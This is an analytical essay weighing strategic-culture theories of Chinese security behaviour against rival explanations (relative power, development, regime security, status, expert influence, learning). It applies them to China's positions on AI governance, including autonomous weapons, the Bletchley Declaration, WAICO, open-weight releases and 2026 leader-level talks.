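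Johnston found a similar result in Mao's writings. Mao believed that only superior force used offensively could finally defeat an enemy, and he had read some of the ancient texts by 1913, before he knew Lenin's work. By 1985, Communist China had used violence in eight of its 11 foreign policy crises (73%), compared with 27% for the Soviet Union, 18% for the United States and 12% for Britain between 1927 and 1985. In the five crises with a superpower in which China started the fighting, the balance of power had just moved in its favour. Johnston warned that a few more cases could change these figures. The balance had also moved in China's favour in many years when it did not fight, so the shift alone did not cause the fighting.

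### Would any strong state have done the same?

A theory based on power alone also predicts that states attack when strong and make peace when weak. Johnston acknowledged the overlap but gave several reasons to think culture still mattered.

Johnston pointed out that hard-line thinking survived great changes in China's situation. It appeared when China was a set of rival kingdoms, when it was an empire facing scattered tribes, and during the Cold War. A dominant empire could have ignored weak neighbours or bought them off, but Chinese empires often attacked them. Johnston also noted that democracies rarely exploit shifts in power against each other. France, for example, reacted very differently to German unification in the 1990s than it had in the 1860s. A change in the balance of power therefore seems to matter only if leaders believe that it threatens them or gives them an opportunity,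 and Johnston thinks this belief comes from culture.

The first quarter of the Ming dynasty provided a more direct test. Years in which the Ming were strong but did not attack were more common then than later. Johnston suggests that the early emperors held back to look like benevolent Confucian rulers while they established their authority. If he is right, culture mattered even when power favoured war, but through the Confucian strand, which he otherwise treats as mostly for show.

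Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War* (2011), explains the same conflicts by relative power. He found that the Song and Ming dynasties usually attacked when strong and defended themselves or negotiated when weak, whatever their Confucian officials preferred. His account needs fewer assumptions than Johnston's and predicts most of the same behaviour. But culture also played a role in the late 1540s, when Confucian ideas made a weak Ming court more aggressive than its strength justified. The court moved towards attacking the Mongols, partly because officials believed Chinese civilisation was morally superior and found "barbarian" control of formerly Chinese land intolerable.

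The historian Joseph Esherick, reviewing *Cultural Realism*, questioned how Johnston classified the evidence. Johnston counted attacks on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory as offensive uses of force, although most people would call that defence. He also attributed restraint to military weakness without considering that rulers might have kept their armies weak because they preferred peace. In that case, Confucian values would have caused the restraint indirectly, but Johnston's method would have attributed it to the balance of power. Esherick admired the book's rigour but expected few China specialists to accept its conclusions.

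Wang is more convincing about when China went to war, because Johnston's theory adds few predictions of its own, but Johnston is more persuasive about how Chinese officials reasoned. Esherick's criticism of Johnston's coding weakens the claim that these officials preferred attack to defence, but not the evidence that many of them saw peace treaties as a way to gain time.

### Sincere belief in a peaceful China

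Huiyun Feng, in *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Johnston. She studied the beliefs of six leaders since 1949, along with their dealings with other states, and found them closer to defensive Confucians than to offensive realists. Her approach has the advantage of studying the people who made the decisions, whereas Johnston had to show that ideas in ancient texts reached Mao, and called his evidence for this "rather spotty". But studies like Feng's have to infer leaders' beliefs largely from what they said. If Johnston is right that Chinese rulers use Confucian language to justify themselves, the Confucian language in their speeches may not reflect what they believed.

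In *China and Strategic Culture* (2002), Andrew Scobell, then at the US Army War College, offers a way to reconcile the two, arguing that both strands affect decisions. In his account, most Chinese leaders sincerely believe that their civilisation is uniquely peaceful and never seeks to expand, but they also assume that any war China fights is just and any military action it takes is defensive. Together, these beliefs make China readier to use force, because its leaders can order an attack without feeling that they have betrayed a peaceful tradition. Scobell calls this combination the "Cult of Defense", and lists a fear of chaos and a heightened sense of threat among its other principles. His main example is the invasion of Vietnam in 1979, China's largest military conflict after Mao's death.

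Scobell adds that leaders also act on how they see other countries' cultures. Chinese strategists saw American strategic culture as expansionist, prone to conflict and obsessed with technology. Someone who holds that view will tend to see a new American weapon as preparation for attack and a similar Chinese weapon as protection.

The Cult of Defense explains how China can describe itself as peaceful and still use force often. A theory that treats the peaceful language as either true or false cannot easily explain this. But the Cult of Defense is hard to disprove. Leaders almost everywhere call their wars defensive, as Scobell notes, and he relies on Chinese officers and officials whose jobs required them to describe China as peaceful. Three years later he conceded that many studies of strategic culture, including his own, had failed to show that culture caused the behaviour.

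Scholars who read much the same classical tradition have found preferences for restraint, for striking first and for striking second. *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026) also rejects the idea of a uniquely peaceful China, but finds a preference for surprising the enemy with an overwhelming first blow and withdrawing once the enemy has learned its lesson. Johnston thought Mao preferred to let the enemy move first. Echevarria (2013), in *Strategic Culture*, thinks the concept has become more popular than its results justify.

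Johnston has become more cautious as well. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023), a talk to American defence analysts, described three strategic cultures within China: a very militaristic one with Maoist and Leninist roots, an ordinary power-political one, and a liberal one that values trade and international institutions. Johnston advised analysts to stop speaking of "Chinese strategic culture" and to ask which type China's present decision-makers hold. This is more realistic than assigning one outlook to a whole country. But an analyst with three cultures to choose from can find one to fit almost any decision afterwards, so the analyst has to choose before the decision is known.

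### The century of humiliation

The "century of humiliation" is a much more recent source of Chinese attitudes than the military classics. The term usually means the period from the First Opium War, which began in 1839, to the Communist victory in 1949. Foreign powers defeated China repeatedly and imposed what the Chinese call unequal treaties. These opened ports, limited the tariffs China could charge and exempted many foreigners from Chinese law. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and later invaded much of the country.

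Memory of this period could make leaders suspicious of rules written by stronger countries, even sensible ones, because foreigners once used treaties to take away China's control over its territory. It could also make technological weakness look like a threat to the country's survival. Mao's class notes as a student, described in Johnston's chapter, contain the idea that weak and lazy states fall behind, decline and are destroyed by others. Chinese schoolchildren still learn that "the backward get beaten" (落后就要挨打).

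China's most direct experience of being denied technology came after the century of humiliation had ended. Western countries restricted sales of advanced goods to Communist China from the early 1950s, and the Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts in 1960. Chinese leaders could therefore resent American chip controls without thinking about the Opium War. The older memory probably makes an ordinary security measure look to them like part of a long effort to keep China down.

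The party has worked to keep the memory alive. Under Mao, official history put more weight on revolution and victory. After the army crushed the protests of 1989, the leadership expanded patriotic education in schools, museums and memorials, and gave much more attention to what foreigners had done to China. In November 2012, shortly after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping took his senior colleagues to a museum exhibition on China's recovery since the Opium War, and used the visit to present his "Chinese dream" of national rejuvenation. A patriotic education law took effect in January 2024.

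The party may use the story of humiliation to win support and to justify policies it wants for other reasons, or its leaders may believe the story, which they learned long before they could use it. According to Paul Godwin's review of Michael Hunt's work, Hunt thought the crisis of the nineteenth century had shaped the party's founders, but he also found that they responded to events and were not bound by ideology. Even a story that began as a tool can constrain the party, because a leader who has taught the public to hate unequal treaties will have trouble signing anything that looks like one.

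China accepts chemical weapons inspections under rules that also bind the other major powers, so the memory of humiliation has not made it refuse all foreign oversight. If that memory matters, it should make China more sensitive to who makes the rules and whether they bind all major powers equally than to inspection itself.

### What each version predicts for AI

Most of these scholars wrote about war, and long before ChatGPT, so predictions about AI have to be inferred from their theories. The theories apply best to autonomous weapons and arms control. Johnston's definition covers only beliefs about military force between states, so using it to explain how regulators test a chatbot would be a stretch. Li Bin's account of "technical lagging" applies more directly to AI because it deals with how Chinese analysts react to new technologies.

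Johnston wrote briefly about global rules in 1996, when he thought China's approach to arms control, the environment and human rights was still to break agreements or let others bear the costs. Applied to AI, this would mean supporting rules that restrain others and avoiding those that restrain China. The hard-line strand is consistent with a weak China signing a treaty that gives it time to catch up, but not one that makes its inferiority permanent.

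| Version | What China should do about AI rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture as context (Gray) | No particular policy, though whatever it does will have a Chinese style | Almost nothing |
| Hard-line strand (Johnston) | Accept limits that buy time, and drop or evade them as it grows stronger | Keeping costly limits after it has caught up |
| Defensive Confucianism (Feng) | Prefer restraint and persuasion, and keep to them as its power grows | Abandoning restraint once it has an advantage |
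| Cult of Defense (Scobell) | Call sincerely for peace, but treat its own military AI as defensive and American AI as a threat | Letting outsiders judge whether its systems are defensive |
| Century of humiliation | Reject unequal rules or technology denial, even at some cost to itself, and accept similar rules as an equal | Rejecting an equal agreement with the same contents, or readily accepting an unequal one |
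| Relative power (Wang), the main rival | Resist limits that lock in a disadvantage, and favour those that preserve an advantage | Behaving very differently from other states in a similar position |

The hard-line strand of strategic culture and relative power are the hardest explanations to tell apart, as they were for the Ming. If China became more willing to limit AI after taking the lead, either could explain the change as an attempt to keep that lead. Comparing China with other countries would help more, because relative power should affect any state that is catching up, whatever its traditions. But an American ally that trailed by the same distance would have less to fear from American AI, so it could behave differently from China for reasons other than culture.

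The humiliation account allows a cleaner comparison because it separates who wrote a rule from what the rule requires. Suppose the United States and its allies wrote a test for dangerous models and asked China to adopt it, and a UN body with Chinese members later proposed the same test. If the burdens and the inspectors were the same, relative power would give China little reason to treat the two proposals differently. A leadership that still thinks in terms of unequal treaties should reject the first and consider the second.

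## Which explanation fits China's positions on AI best?

China mostly behaves as one would expect of a country that is close behind the leader in AI, wants to sell its technology and wants a say in the rules. Its relative power explains most of what it refuses to accept. The pursuit of economic development explains why it lets companies publish their models, and the wish for status explains many of its public gestures. Strategic culture may account for some of its language and suspicion, but it does not explain well why China changed its position when it did.

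### Six rivals to strategic culture

The relative power explanation, which Chris McGuire argues most firmly, is that a country that is behind resists limits that would lock in the gap. Many Chinese experts think Washington follows the same logic and wants limits that would preserve its lead. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written a few months after the 2024 Geneva talks, they saw American negotiating strategy as disingenuous or as a way "to lock China into second place".

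A second explanation is economic development. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which Sheehan quoted in 2024. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which leaders promote growth when they think Chinese technology is weak and tighten political control when they feel confident.

In 2021 the Chinese economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and prepared strict rules on recommendation algorithms. In 2022 growth fell to 3.1%, and ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) still drafted very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, but softened them within three months.

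Confidence in technology and the state of the economy moved in the same direction in both periods, so either could have caused the change in policy. But in 2025, DeepSeek's success restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. Beijing then pushed AI into industry and did not propose new controls on exporting models until October 2026. This suggests that the economy influenced policy more than confidence did, at least for a year and a half.

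Other analysts explain China's positions mainly by regime security. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes AI safety in China as political control. Project Syndicate's article applies a similar argument to diplomacy. According to the article, the Chinese saw the Geneva talks as mainly about relations with the United States, and the leadership would not leave such talks to technical experts.

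Julian Gewirtz gives some weight to status. He thinks Beijing agreed to talk partly because other countries expected the two leading powers to act. Matt Sheehan emphasises the influence of experts and agencies. For example, scholars published proposals for softening the 2023 rules, and Baidu lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sheehan also sees evidence of learning, as Chinese scientists and then officials came to believe that advanced AI is dangerous.

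Most of these analysts accept more than one explanation. But each explanation makes different predictions, which evidence could contradict:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative power | China rejects limits that freeze its disadvantage and supports limits on weapons that only its rivals have | Accepting a costly limit while behind |
| Economic development | China avoids rules that slow the use or sale of its AI | Giving up large sales for safety when the economy is weak |
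| Regime security | Political content and party control come before other risks | Letting foreigners or companies weaken that control for some other benefit |
| Status | China seeks visible roles, equal standing with Washington and the support of poorer states | Passing up popular positions that cost it little |
| Agencies and experts | Policy changes when a different agency or group of advisers gains influence | The same policy whoever is in charge |
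| Learning about danger | Concern rises after new evidence, and China pays some cost to reduce the risk | Better evidence of danger but no costly action |

### Six turning points

In the next table, "yes" means that the explanation predicts the move, and "no" means that it predicts something else. "Unclear" means that it makes no prediction or could support either answer. The culture column covers the versions of the cultural explanation in the previous section, which are not always consistent with each other.

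| Turning point | Power | Development | Regime security | Status | Agencies, experts | Learning | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower position on autonomous weapons, 2016–18 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Bletchley signature, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
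| WAICO, 2025–26 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Continued open-weight release | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Leader-level AI talks, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Relative power best explains why China went from supporting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons to defining them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon qualifies. Bode, Huelss and colleagues argue in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Chinese officials mainly feared that more advanced countries would use such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". A broad ban would have restrained those countries, but it became less attractive once China had its own AI plan and the PLA could expect to have the weapons too.

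A compromise between the foreign ministry and the PLA would also explain the change, although nobody has shown that there was one. The learning explanation predicts the opposite change, because nothing had happened to make the weapons less dangerous. A desire for status would explain why China announced that it supported a ban, but not why it chose a narrow definition, since that disappointed the countries that wanted a broad one.

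Concern for regime security could lead China either to limit autonomous weapons or to build them. Elsa Kania thought the party would distrust weapons it could not control. But Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports a suggestion by Georgetown researchers that the PLA is automating partly because China's leaders distrust its officers. More than half of the PLA's top officers have lost their posts since 2022. China's development goals explain little about its position on weapons. Strategic culture can explain its suspicion of American weapons, but that suspicion was present in both 2016 and 2018, so it cannot by itself explain any change in China's position between those years.

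China's concern for status explains well why it signed the Bletchley Declaration, because Chinese officials feared being excluded from rule-making. Expert influence and learning also explain it well, since leading Chinese scientists had been warning about advanced AI all year and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a science vice-minister and former AI researcher, to the summit. Concerns about relative power, development and regime security gave China no reason to sign or to refuse, as the declaration required nothing of it.

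China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration counts against the humiliation account, the cultural explanation that would lead us to expect China to resist an agreement led by Britain, its enemy in the First Opium War. China signed even though Britain had chosen the guests and the agenda. This is weak evidence against the account, though, because the declaration contained no rule for China to resent.

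**The nuclear statement.** The party has good reason to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons with its own leader, and a joint statement with the American president gave China equal standing. The promise also had features that Chinese arms control experts like, since it declared an intention, applied equally to both countries and involved no inspections. However, the United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, so Chinese culture was not necessary for such a promise. It is unclear whether relative power explains the statement, because the statement did not affect the gap between the two arsenals. No known accident or contest between agencies explains it, and it had no economic effect.

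WAICO gave China the leadership of an international organisation and closer ties with countries that might buy its AI. Its language of equality and opposition to blocs also fits the humiliation account. Learning does not explain WAICO well, because a government that mainly wanted to reduce the danger would have sought some power for the organisation to test models.

The other verdicts are less certain. A country that is behind may want allies, but few of WAICO's members can help China make advanced chips. The principle that each government regulates its own AI suits the party, but the party already defended it without WAICO. The influence of particular agencies cannot be judged, because too little is known about which ones pushed for the organisation.

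Development best explains China's position on open-weight models. Chinese companies gain users and developers by publishing their models, and China gains goodwill abroad. The regime-security explanation predicts tighter control, since anyone can remove the political filters from a downloaded model. But this does the party little harm, because companies that offer services inside China still have to keep the filters.

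Learning also predicts more caution than Beijing showed. TC260 discussed the danger of open models in 2025, and the largest one so far came out the following July. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute suggests in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) that this is because Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American laboratories' alignment and security work. A company with that expectation can know about a danger and still leave others to address it.

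Relative power fits China's early open releases of AI models, because a follower can win customers by giving away what the leader sells. If it were the full explanation, control should have tightened as the gap closed. In July 2026, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) described Chinese models as almost on par with American ones, yet companies were still publishing them. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October came late and still allowed open release after registration, so relative power fits only partly. The influence of government agencies is unclear because companies make most of these decisions. No version of strategic culture covers whether a government should let its companies give software away.

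**Talks between leaders.** Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi that year, while Xi had strengthened his global position. The development explanation also fits, because the incident channel came with a longer trade truce. The learning explanation fits the timing, because Mythos and later incidents gave both governments new reasons to worry.

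But the timing also depended on Washington. Trump's officials had mocked AI safety until spring 2026, and Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that he thought the Americans were the ones pushing the subject. An American change of mind is not evidence for a theory of Chinese behaviour. The status explanation has a problem too. If Beijing had badly wanted to look like a leader, it would probably have published a clear agenda, but Xiao complained in September that it had not done so and had left Washington to shape much of the discussion.

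The role of relative power is unclear because the talks imposed no limits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Regime security gives the party a reason to want warning of foreign hacking, but also a reason to reveal little about its own systems. Trade officials replaced diplomats in the talks, but this does not show which agency wanted them or why. Culture had not changed since the two years without talks.

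Status has the most "yes" verdicts, five out of six, but this does not make it the best explanation overall. Most of the turning points were public gestures that required China to give up little, and status predicts those well. It is less useful when a popular position would require a larger sacrifice. China's abstention in the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, for example, is what relative power would predict.

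### Do other countries behave the same way?

If countries with very different traditions take the same position, something they share explains it better than any one country's culture. Autonomous weapons are the best-documented case. Russia, like China, prefers national measures. In 2021 it said that the "specific forms and methods" of human control should be left to states, according to Bode and colleagues. Both countries also want to keep the talks in Geneva. The United States calls "appropriate" human judgement a flexible term and says that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. India and Israel also opposed new measures when Bode and colleagues were writing.

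These countries share an interest in building such weapons, which explains their reluctance better than Confucian tradition or the memory of the Opium War does. They present that reluctance differently. Hiebert reports that a Russian diplomat at the UN in 2023 acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control, then said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Chinese diplomats endorse human control and support a ban, but define the weapons so that a ban would change little. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) finds "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of how people and machines should share control. Culture might explain why China wants to look more restrained than Russia, but so might its need for support from poorer countries.

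Chinese and American reactions to proposals for slowing AI development are also alike. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, as Qi reported in the *Global Times*. Gao Wen made a similar argument in Hong Kong. Sheehan and Zhuang found that scepticism in China's technology and policy circles mirrored the American reaction.

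Neither relative power nor culture easily explains this comparison. A country in the lead should welcome a freeze that preserves its lead, but Johnson opposed one. American politicians may doubt that China would comply, or they may want a larger lead. Fear of being overtaken seems to affect the leader and the follower similarly.

A third comparison is with other nuclear powers. Like China, France refused to join the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France was a Western democracy and an American ally, but it too had acquired nuclear weapons late and did not want older nuclear powers to limit its arsenal. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and calls it discriminatory, as China once did. India is less useful for testing the humiliation account, because British colonialism also gave Indians reasons to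 distrust foreign rules.

In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan said Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists. Gewirtz replied by asking whether Japan, where a religious cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, is unusually anxious about AI. If it isn't, national experience probably matters less than what officials believe AI can do. Nobody there had the evidence to answer him.

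### What culture may still explain

Culture is probably the best explanation for how China expresses its positions. Xi's "symphony" of nations and China's insistence on equality come from a long diplomatic tradition. Wording still affects negotiations, because a foreign government that presents a rule as universal will probably get a better hearing in Beijing than one that presents it as American leadership.

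China's choice of venue is harder to attribute to culture, because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and China has a veto in Geneva. Its dislike of inspection could come from the memory of unequal treaties, but it could also come from the ordinary caution of a weaker military power.

Culture is worst at explaining the timing of policy changes and reversals. China had the same traditions when it supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and when it stopped mentioning one two years later. The traditions were also the same when Chinese officials showed little interest in American proposals for AI talks and when they agreed to talk. Something else must explain these changes, such as a new AI model, a weaker economy or a different government in Washington.

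The strongest defence of a cultural explanation is that relative power does not determine what leaders fear. According to McGuire, leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and argue that Soviet arms control concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An officer who has learned history this way may see an American offer to limit AI as a trap, even if the limit would make China safer. An explanation based on relative power alone cannot account for that reaction, because it assumes that leaders can recognise a good bargain.

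openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* makes a similar argument about national memory. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, his words recalled the Opium Wars. Beijing has since held up purchases of American chips that its companies want and need. A simple theory of relative power would have China buy every chip it could get and use them to catch up.

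However, any government might worry about depending on a rival for an essential technology, whatever its citizens learned at school. Gewirtz attributes the restrictions to geopolitical risk and American leverage. The memory of the Opium Wars may strengthen the worry, but we cannot tell how much from the chip restrictions alone.

McGuire's own history of arms control also weakens the cultural explanation. He notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of it, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. He thinks Chinese leaders are more sceptical of arms control partly because they never had such an experience. But the United States and the Soviet Union had very different cultures, and both changed quickly after the crisis. This is better evidence that governments learn from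 danger than that China has a lasting outlook on arms control.

The lesson the PLA drew from the Soviet collapse is also only a few decades old. Officers could teach the next generation a different lesson, and Wu Riqiang has in effect asked them to by calling for "nuclear learning". The cultural defence is therefore more convincing when it refers to specific beliefs held by people now in office than when it treats those beliefs as permanently Chinese.

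### Reading culture into ordinary interests

Foreigners can easily attribute a Chinese view to tradition when it reflects China's interests. Researchers in China often imagine general AI developing slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans more often expect software to improve itself rapidly. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, argues that each country imagines the future its own strengths would produce. China has strong manufacturing and too few chips, while the United States has plenty of chips and weaker manufacturing. This explanation is simpler than linking the Chinese view to a practical or holistic way of thinking.

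Cultural explanations can be given for American behaviour too. In the same collection of interviews, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk says that the people building AI in the West have been shaped by the science fiction they read when they were young. He calls this a hot take, and it has the same weakness as many cultural explanations of China, in that investors, chips and competitors could explain much of American companies' behaviour without it.

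Some Chinese scholars explain the differences between China and the US without referring to culture. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying describes the two countries' approaches to general AI as "rational strategic choices" that depend on their institutions, stage of development and aims. Qi Haotian describes military competition in almost symmetrical terms. He says both countries fear falling behind, are unwilling to look weak, and want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour, so they could "win the race but lose security".

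These essays are in English and appeared just after the two governments had agreed to talk, so the scholars had a reason to present China as a normal country with normal interests. But scholars with a diplomatic purpose could just as easily have praised China's peaceful traditions, as official speeches often do. The lack of cultural arguments is at least a reason for foreigners not to assume that culture is the main explanation for China's positions.

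### Explanations that predict the same thing

The relative power and learning explanations are hard to separate because both depend on how capable Chinese models are. As the models improve, China gains influence over international rules and its officials see more dangerous model behaviour at home. Gewirtz argues more generally that countries cannot separate advances in capability from greater vulnerability. Xi warned about loss of control in July 2026, the same month Kimi K3 was released, so his warning could reflect new fear, new confidence or both.

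Regime security and learning also lead to some of the same policies. A party that fears losing political control and a regulator that fears runaway software would both want to monitor AI agents. The official warnings about OpenClaw covered both leaked data and misinformation, so they do not show which fear mattered more to the leadership.

Development, status, relative power and humiliation all predict that China would support WAICO and oppose American chip controls. An official could hold all four motives and never have to choose between them, because no government has offered China a deal in which they conflict. A binding limit that reduced a serious danger but kept China behind and cost its companies sales would create such a conflict.
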